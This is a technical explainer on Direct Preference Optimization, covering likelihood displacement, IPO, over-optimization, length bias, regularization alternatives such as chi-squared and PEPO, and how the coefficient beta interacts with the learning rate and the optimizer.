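This score is the expression from Jian and colleagues with its sign reversed and internal states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The researchers sorted a public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, while in low-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

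The refusal experiment is the most relevant to capable models because it started with two that were already post-trained, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt, and an automatic judge ranked refusals above compliance. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

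When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more, so this fix requires discarding most of the dataset. DPO also caused no displacement on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, so the risk is greatest when a good model supplies both answers and they barely differ. A high-quality source does not remove the risk, and in other experiments pairs of strong answers made a weaker model worse.

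It is less clear where the probability goes when answers are long. Jian and colleagues argue that it goes mainly to the answer that was already most likely under the model. They sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, then built preference pairs from five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO raised the probability of the five correct answers and lowered that of the five incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the answer they had left out. The experiment covered only one question and one very small model. Razin and colleagues, who studied larger models, consider the general case open.

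### Why some decline is normal

Part of the decline follows from the choice of reference model. Averaged over answers that the reference model writes, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

which is zero before training and negative after any change. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the log-ratios −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, so the average was −0.33 even though the policy had improved.

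Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference model, so Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues conclude that the answers' average implicit reward should fall during DPO. In their runs with Pythia 2.8B, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both fell when the model had first been fine-tuned this way. Without that fine-tuning, the chosen answers' implicit reward stayed above zero. This can't fully explain displacement, since Razin and colleagues also found it in models that had skipped SFT. But it means that a fall in the chosen answers' implicit reward is not in itself a sign of failure.

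### Labels that always agree, and the IPO loss

As the previous section noted, widening the margins always lowers the loss if no labels conflict. Azar and colleagues base an objection to DPO on this. If everyone prefers one answer, the modelled probability must reach 1 to fit the labels, and at any beta $\sigma(\beta \times \text{margin})$ reaches 1 only at an infinite margin. A larger beta only reduces the margin needed for a given probability below 1. For example, a probability of 99% takes a margin of 46 at a beta of 0.1 and 4.6 at a beta of 1. The policy that minimizes the loss therefore gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty was supposed to be.

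Unanimous labels are common in small datasets. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three annotators will all pick it about half the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects RLHF less because engineers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. They acknowledge that stopping training early helps, but then the stopping time determines how far the model moves from the reference model, which beta was meant to control.

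They trace the problem to what the objective rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) maximizes the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss pulls the margin towards a fixed target:

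$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. Margins of 4 and 6 both have a loss of 1, and training would reduce the margin of 6. If annotators split 80 to 20 on a pair, the best margin for that pair alone is 3 under IPO and 13.9 under DPO. If they are unanimous, the best margin is 5 under IPO and infinite under DPO.

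The paper's tests were small. With three actions and one consistent ranking, DPO learned to choose the top action every time at every beta, whereas IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as beta rose. In a test with four actions and a beta of 0.1, DPO favoured an action that won 99% of its comparisons with one rival but only 25% with each of the other two. IPO favoured an action that won 75% of its comparisons with each rival.

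*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target can be too small to correct the reference model. In the worked pair, the rejected answer starts 2 units ahead. With a beta of 0.5, the target margin is 1, so a policy with zero loss still prefers the rejected answer. IPO doesn't prevent displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not the probability of each. The healthy and displaced updates in the table have the same IPO loss, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well.

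IPO is still in use. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) bases its theory on IPO because its solution separates the effect of the sampled answers from that of the reference model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in safety training and describes it as resolving DPO's over-optimization, though experiments on language models support a weaker claim.

### Over-optimization

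The term "overoptimization" comes from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judges, trained a second on its labels, and optimized a policy against the second. Pushing the second model's score too high can lower the score from the first. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would behave the same way.

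Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss is zero once beta times the margin reaches 1. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, testing each combination of model and method at seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after 25% of a single pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimized almost at once. IPO was less prone to the problem, and with the largest model it showed little or none.

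Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. As the likelihood of the chosen answers fell, the win rate first improved and then declined, so likelihood was not a simple guide either. The researchers conclude that likelihood must fall for the win rate to improve, but the curves show only that the two occurred together.

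They attribute this to the gap in coverage described in the previous section. Many policies fit the same comparisons equally well, including some that favour answers nobody has judged. In a simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also describes the implicit reward as poorly calibrated where the reference model's probability is small. For example, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million gives the same implicit reward as raising another's from one in a thousand to near certainty.

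These were small models on a narrow task, but later work found the same pattern in larger ones. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models, scored by GPT-4. They measured how often each trained model beat the model it started from on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. With DPO, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell. Checkpoints with a higher validation loss often had better win rates, and stopping at the lowest loss missed the best checkpoint.

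This rules out using the loss to decide when to stop training. The researchers take it as proof that early stopping is not an option at all, but a developer can still generate answers from several checkpoints and have them judged. Doing so takes time and money, but not nearly enough to justify switching to another training method.

### Longer answers

Some over-optimization shows up as longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets whose chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The lengths were 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue, and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data. Lower values of beta gave longer answers.

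Their repair subtracts a cost $\alpha$ per token from the reward. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)] + \alpha\,[|y_c| - |y_r|]\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer. The extra term is 0.2, which lowers the pair's initial gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.45. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.55. Training thus learns less from pairs in which length could explain the preference.

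This brought lengths back close to those of the SFT model without a significant change in overall win rate. Among runs with similar answer lengths, it improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers, so the overall win rates probably understate the benefit. But over-optimization also has causes other than length. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added the same term to their runs, the win rate still rose and then fell, perhaps more sharply. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a later method that changes how the loss counts the likelihood of long answers. It shortened output by 10–40% while improving performance.

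### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The simplest repair for displacement adds an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the added term is 3.9 for the healthy update and 4.4 for the displaced one, so their losses now differ. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

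However, the SFT term keeps pulling the policy towards the chosen answers even when they have not lost any probability. If the model already writes better answers than those in the data, this trains it to imitate worse ones, which preference pairs were supposed to avoid. Barla and colleagues found that DPO with an SFT term beat the starting model 69.7% of the time for Llama and 72.4% for Mistral, the lowest figures among the three fixes they compared.

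DPO-Positive, a 2024 method by Pal and colleagues, instead adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The healthy update raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 1, so it incurs no penalty. The displaced update lowers it by 4 and is penalized. This avoids constant imitation, but by the argument above about the reference model, the penalty can also discourage useful changes. If the chosen answers resemble samples from the reference model, any change to the policy, useful or harmful, must lower their log-probability on average. Razin and colleagues tested the constant SFT term, so their refusal results don't show whether a conditional penalty would do as well.

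Jian and colleagues combine both ideas. One level of their method does SFT, and a second level runs DPO with a penalty whenever the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 2, the penalty would be proportional to 1. If the chosen answer's gradient is longer, a small step on that pair can't lower the chosen answer's probability. They report better reasoning accuracy than with standard DPO, but the method needs a nested optimization, and its penalty requires differentiating through gradients.

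### Chi-squared regularization

Another approach changes the measure of distance from the reference model. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly, so a large increase in a rare answer costs little. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1$$

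Suppose there are two possible answers and the policy raises the probability of the rarer one from 0.001 under the reference model to 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.37, but the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. A policy trained with the chi-squared penalty therefore needs much stronger evidence before it favours an answer that the reference model rarely writes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the resulting algorithm as provably robust to over-optimization, unlike standard DPO.

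According to the proof, the amount of data DPO needs depends on how well the data cover every policy the model could adopt. With chi-squared regularization, it depends only on how well they cover the policy one hopes to match. Barla and colleagues measure coverage by summing $\pi^2/\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ over the answers, where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the training answers. If that distribution is 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03 over three answers, a policy that always gives the second answer scores 1.08, close to the ideal of 1, while one that always gives the third scores 33. DPO's guarantee must account for the score of 33 even if the second answer is the best.

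The guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the training answers. In a test by Barla and colleagues, the data covered the best of three answers well, but the reference model almost never gave it. Chi-squared regularization treated that answer as uncertain, and the trained model favored a worse one. Real datasets often break the assumption too. The answers in UltraFeedback and the Qwen answers used for Olmo 3 did not come from the model being trained. On UltraFeedback, models trained with the method still beat their starting models 70.7% of the time for Llama and 82.8% for Mistral.

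### Requiring several policies to agree: PEPO

Barla and colleagues designed Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO) for data of unknown origin. It splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a loss that encourages slightly smaller margins. It then puts the policies' probabilities for each answer on a common scale and makes the answer's final probability proportional to the lowest of them.

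Suppose, ignoring that correction, that three policies give answer A probabilities of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.02, and answer B probabilities of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.19. A has the higher average, but PEPO strongly favours B because B's lowest probability is 0.19 and A's is 0.02. A quirk that one policy learned from its own share of the data has little effect unless the others learned it too.

To sample exactly from this combination, the program has one policy propose an answer, then accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer divided by the proposer's own. When the first policy proposes, the program accepts the former answer 7% of the time and the latter 95%. This can take many attempts when the policies disagree, so the large experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

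With that approximation, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. At its best epoch, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral, and it did better than chi-squared regularization and the SFT term on both models. PEPO's developers ran these comparisons on one dataset and one benchmark. The proof applies only when prompts and answers are treated as entries in a finite table, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text.

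PEPO's policies share one frozen model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so memory use grows little, but generation is slower than with DPO because every policy must score the text. More policies also leave less data for each. Two were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama, and adding more made the smaller models worse. PEPO produces a rule for combining policies instead of a single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of post-training but can't supply the starting checkpoint for a further stage, such as reinforcement learning.

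## What the coefficient beta controls

In DPO, a smaller beta allows the best policy to lie further from the reference model. But beta also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller beta makes each training step weaker. How far the model moves in a real run depends on both effects, the learning rate, and the optimizer.

### Beta in the ideal optimum

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and B's reward is higher by 1. The best policy multiplies the odds of B by $e^{1/\beta}$:

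| Beta | Best probability of B | Best margin of B over A | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 10 | 2.30 |

In the usual reading of beta, the policy still gives the worse answer most of the time when beta is 1, but almost never when beta is 0.1.

The table assumes the reward gap is known, but DPO trains only on which answer annotators picked. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) adds a noise scale $s$ to the Bradley-Terry model, so that annotators prefer B with probability $\sigma(\text{reward gap}/s)$. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty, the coefficient in the DPO loss becomes $\lambda/s$. A beta of 0.1 can therefore mean a KL weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or 0.2 with a noise scale of 2, and we can't tell which from preference data. The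 standard derivation sets $s$ to 1.

### Beta in the gradient

DPO computes no KL divergence during training, so the policy slows down only because the gradient fades as the margin $\Delta$ grows:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta}\right| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

A larger beta makes the initial push stronger but also makes it shrink sooner as the margin grows. The margin is zero at the start, so the initial push is $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.005 at a beta of 0.01. At a margin of 100, the push is about 0.000005 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.0027 at a beta of 0.01.

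Kruzhilov confirmed on a real model that DPO's initial gradient is proportional to beta. Across a twentyfold range of betas, the size of the first logged gradient divided by beta was constant to within about 2%. In IPO, the variant with a fixed target margin, the initial gradient is instead weighted by $1/\beta$, so lowering beta strengthens the early steps, and a value tuned for DPO does not carry over.

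### Where training stops

Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance $\tau$. Once the push on a pair falls below $\tau$, that pair no longer moves the model noticeably. The tolerance lumps together gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

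When beta is $2\tau$ or less, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the push is below the tolerance $\tau$ from the first step, so the model learns nothing. Above that range, the achievable margin rises steeply, peaks at a beta of about $4.6\tau$, and then shrinks roughly as $\log(\beta/\tau)/\beta$. An intermediate beta should therefore produce the largest change at a fixed learning rate.

To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the same learning rate throughout. The table sets the results beside the formula's ceiling for a single pair, with $\tau$ at 0.0006:

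| Beta | Ceiling from the formula | Mean margin on held-out pairs | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The KL divergence rises to a peak near a beta of 0.0025 and then falls, whereas the usual reading predicts a steady fall down the table. A KL of 1.00 per token is a very large change. It means that the trained policy gives a typical token it writes about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model would.

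Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same sweep, so the fit supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that anyone could predict the peak in advance. The measured margins are only about a third of the ceiling, but the ceiling describes one idealized pair, not an average. The model also moved by 0.35 per token at a beta of 0.001, which is in the dead zone where the formula allows no learning.

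From 0.003 upwards, the KL divergence falls as beta rises, which matches the usual interpretation of beta. The betas most people use are above the peak, at least with these settings. But in Kruzhilov's model the tolerance is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times lower would move the peak to near 0.03.

### How much AdamW hides

SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and takes the step. Language-model training more often uses AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Halving beta halves the gradient, but it halves the estimate as well, so the factor cancels. If $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the gradient and its square with beta divided out, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the main part of the step is

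$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. The multiplier matters only when beta is so small that $\epsilon/\beta$ is comparable to $\sqrt{v}$. From training logs, Kruzhilov estimates that the step is halved at a beta of about 0.00001 for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B. These thresholds apply at the start of training and drop as gradients grow. AdamW runs on UltraFeedback are consistent with these estimates. At betas of 0.000001 and below, the loss stayed near its starting value of 0.693 and the KL divergence near zero, while a beta of 0.001 produced clear learning.

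With AdamW and a beta of 0.01 or more, the dead zone therefore does not matter in practice, and the usual reading is the better guide. But AdamW cancels only the factor of beta common to every pair's gradient. Beta still affects the point at which a pair's gradient fades, and the learning rate and number of steps still limit how far the model can move. A short run may end before beta makes much difference.

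Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by beta and subtracting a constant. This leaves the minimum unchanged, but the initial gradient with respect to the log-ratio margin now has magnitude one half at every beta, which separates the effect of beta from that of the learning rate. The change makes tuning easier to follow but doesn't produce a better model. In eight paired runs with the learning rate rescaled to match, results on two benchmarks did not differ significantly from those of standard DPO.

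### Why losses at different betas cannot be compared

The DPO loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 at a beta of 0.01 and a margin of 50 at a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the log-probability gap has moved twice as far in the first case.

Kruzhilov found two real runs that match in this way. Both trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD, and the run with half the beta had twice the learning rate:

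| Beta | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL per token | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4% |

The two models had about the same loss, but one moved about three times as far from the reference model and scored 14 points lower. In other pairs of runs, one model's KL divergence from the reference was about 2 to 10 times the other's. The losses matched less closely on one noisy dialogue dataset.

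To compare runs with different betas, Kruzhilov computes the validation loss with beta fixed at 1 and the reference model left out, which gives $-\log\sigma(\log\pi(y_c) - \log\pi(y_r))$. This puts all runs on one scale. The loss still falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected recorded answers widens, so it doesn't measure whether the model writes better answers.

### A sweep with abrupt changes

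Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports that small changes in beta can abruptly change what a model can do. Pollanen trained three base models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) at 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps, with four pairs per step. Pollanen then tested the models on 14 fixed items covering logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. The scores are differences in log-probability per token, and a positive score means the model favours the correct behaviour.

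Mistral's average logic score was −0.23 at a beta of 0.006, +0.16 at 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009, +0.04 at 0.010, +0.15 at 0.012 and −0.04 at 0.015. Pollanen compares this narrow band of positive scores to a phase transition. LLaMA's logic score stayed negative and Qwen's scores changed smoothly, so only Mistral showed this pattern in the study.

The evidence for a sharp transition is weak. The logic average rests on three items, and at a beta of 0.010 one of them scored +2.38 while the others scored −0.62 and −1.62. Small changes in that average can reverse its sign, and repeating a run with another random seed sometimes did. Pollanen also reports that Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at a beta of 0.02 while its logic score was "strongly negative". But the logic score at that point in the sweep is −0.02, well above the −0.65 at the bottom of the range.

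Choosing beta by preference margin can be misleading. In LLaMA, runs that ended with a larger margin tended to have lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 betas, and the run with the largest margin was one of the worst at logic. Mistral showed no such pattern for logic (+0.27), but its runs with larger margins tended to score lower on format and negation.

Pollanen also tested whether the training path affects the result. Some Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, while others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then another 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the direct runs and −0.12 for the two-stage runs. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.032, and a rank test that makes fewer assumptions gave 0.0625. Format scores fell too.

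Pollanen concludes that training at a higher beta does damage that lowering beta later can't undo. But the two-stage runs also trained for twice as long, and DPO often makes models worse when it continues too long. The comparison doesn't include runs of 400 steps at 0.01, which would separate the two explanations. It does show that the final value of beta alone doesn't determine the final model, but that would be true of almost any training setting.

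The paper describes a larger beta as stronger "alignment pressure", the opposite of the usual reading. That description fits the first training steps, when the gradient for each pair is weighted by $\beta/2$, but not the optimum, where a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Under the usual reading, the higher beta at the start of the two-stage runs was the more cautious setting, so the extra 200 steps are a more plausible explanation than the higher beta.

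### Changing beta or the reference model during training

If one beta doesn't suit all pairs, training could adjust it. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first tested how the best beta depends on the data. They started with human-labelled dialogues, in which the two answers are often close in quality. They then made a second version by replacing the rejected answers with the output of a small fine-tuned model. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher beta helped on the altered ones. The altered pairs differ in the source of the rejected answer as well as in the quality gap, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

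Their method, β-DPO, sets beta for each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average gap in implicit reward, $M_0$ is a running average of that gap, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta_0$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch whose gap is 0.4 above the running average gets a beta of 0.12. The method also drops a fifth of the pairs, mostly those with unusual gaps. On dialogue with Pythia 2.8B, the two changes together raised the win rate from 51.5% to 57.1%. The adjustment alone gave 55.2% and the filtering alone gave 53.4%.

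Setting beta separately for each pair by the same formula performed poorly. When 40% of the data came from the altered set, standard DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch version 34.9% and the per-pair version 16.8%. Wu and colleagues explain that the per-pair version gives individual outliers extreme betas.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, made per-pair control work with a different criterion. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates whether a slightly different beta would have separated the two answers better. This needs no extra training runs, because the best policies at different betas are related. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy at one beta, the best policy at $\beta/\lambda$ is proportional to

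$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

ε-DPO approximates this token by token by mixing the logits of the current policy and the reference model, which training has to compute anyway. It tries $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 0.099 and 0.101 for a beta of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. If the separation changes steadily in one direction across the three values, the pair gets the beta with the wider separation. The average over the batch becomes the starting beta for the next step, so small adjustments can add up.

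When the implicit rewards of two answers are close, β-DPO lowers beta to allow bolder updates, whereas ε-DPO tends to raise it. Lee and colleagues note that raising beta scales up the pair's gradient. Each method therefore relies on a different one of beta's two effects. AdamW doesn't remove the gradient effect here, because it rescales the batch's combined gradient and leaves each pair's share of it unchanged.

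Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), described in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), keeps beta fixed and updates the reference model during training. It either blends a fraction of the policy's weights into the reference model at every step or replaces the reference model with the policy at fixed intervals. Each replacement resets every margin to zero and every gradient weight to 0.5, so pairs that had nearly stopped contributing to the gradient affect training again. The policy's total distance from the original model then depends on both beta and how often the reference model changes.

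All three methods have results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on pairs of its own answers that a small preference model had ranked:

| Method | What changes during training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | Nothing | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | Beta, by batch | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
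| TR-DPO, gradual | Reference model, every step | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, periodic | Reference model, every 32 steps | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| ε-DPO | Beta, by pair | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

Standard DPO adds 14.3 points on the length-adjusted measure, and the refinements add another 2.5 to 6.1. Lee and colleagues copied the β-DPO and TR-DPO figures from the original papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. TR-DPO does best on the raw win rate, which doesn't correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

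TR-DPO's results also vary with the model. With Pythia 6.9B, the gradual version lost to standard DPO more often than it won, on both dialogue and summaries. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO gave better answers than DPO at the same KL divergence when the divergence was large. Lee and colleagues, using a different model and judge, found that it diverged further than DPO and performed worse than ε-DPO at equal divergence. The case for moving the reference model is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

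### A beta of 5 and a beta of 0.1

Published betas differ by a factor of 50 even within one family of models. The Allen Institute for AI's first *OLMo* (2024) report gives a beta of 0.1. For the institute's later OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) lists a beta of 5 in the released recipe. The later recipe uses a different loss, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

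$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h_\theta(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{h_\theta(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right)$$

If both answers have 500 tokens, a beta of 5 in this length-normalized loss equals a beta of 5/500 = 0.01 in the standard one, which is ten times smaller than a standard beta of 0.1. A beta of 5 matches that 0.1 only when both answers have 50 tokens, and for answers of 2,000 tokens it corresponds to 0.0025.

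When answers differ in length, no single factor converts a beta for the standard loss into one for the length-normalized loss. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected one has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of −4. The standard loss at a beta of 0.1 gives a reward gap of 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6. The length-normalized loss at a beta of 5 gives 5 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.15, and each token in the short answer has four times the influence of a token in the long one. Length normalization changes how much each pair and token influences training, as well as the scale of beta.

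Papers don't always make clear whether the loss includes division by length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states the division explicitly and trains OLMo 2 7B with a beta of 5. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) also uses a beta of 5, for DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, but prints the standard formula without the division. For 500-token answers, using that formula with a beta of 5 would make the effective beta 500 times larger than in the length-normalized loss.

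### What to measure when choosing beta

The most direct check is to measure the KL divergence from the reference model, which beta is supposed to control. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the trained policy on held-out prompts, averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over them, and dividing by the number of tokens. This requires generating some text and running the reference model over it once. Unlike the loss, the estimate is comparable across betas and across both forms of the loss. Answer quality should be measured too, since a model with a large KL divergence can be either better or badly degraded. Tracking the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately shows whether both are falling while the margin between them grows.

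The evaluation of quality also has to cover abilities that the preference data don't, with enough test items that no single one can reverse the result. A difference between neighbouring betas is credible only if it persists when the random seed changes. Because beta and the learning rate interact, sweeping one while holding the other fixed can miss the best combination.

The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of beta. *GroupDPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model using a DPO variant that compares several answers to each prompt, plus an SFT term. At betas of 2, 5, 10 and 15, the average mathematics scores at an intermediate checkpoint were between 50.6 and 51.2. By the end of training, they had fallen to 46.5, 47.2, 50.4 and 49.6, respectively. A larger beta mostly limited the decline from training too long. Without the SFT term, the run at a beta of 2 scored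 38.2 after 200 steps and zero at the end.

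## Comparisons with reinforcement learning: quality, data and computing cost

Calling DPO more efficient than reinforcement learning can mean that it needs fewer labelled pairs, generates fewer answers during training or takes less computing time. DPO doesn't inherently need fewer labelled pairs than PPO, because PPO can train its reward model on the same pairs. DPO takes less computing time mainly because it doesn't generate answers during training.

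| Method | Needed at the start | Answers generated during training | What scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO (fixed dataset) | Labelled pairs | None | Nothing |
| PPO | Labelled pairs for the reward model | New answers throughout | Reward model |
| GRPO on checkable tasks | Prompts with known solutions | A group per prompt | A program |
| Online DPO | Prompts and a scorer | At least two per prompt | Reward model or program |

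### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of at most 6 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model, had to continue the openings of film reviews so that the reviews were positive. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could plot reward against KL divergence across 22 runs of DPO and other methods. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Both methods maximize the same objective, so the PPO runs must have fallen short of its optimum.

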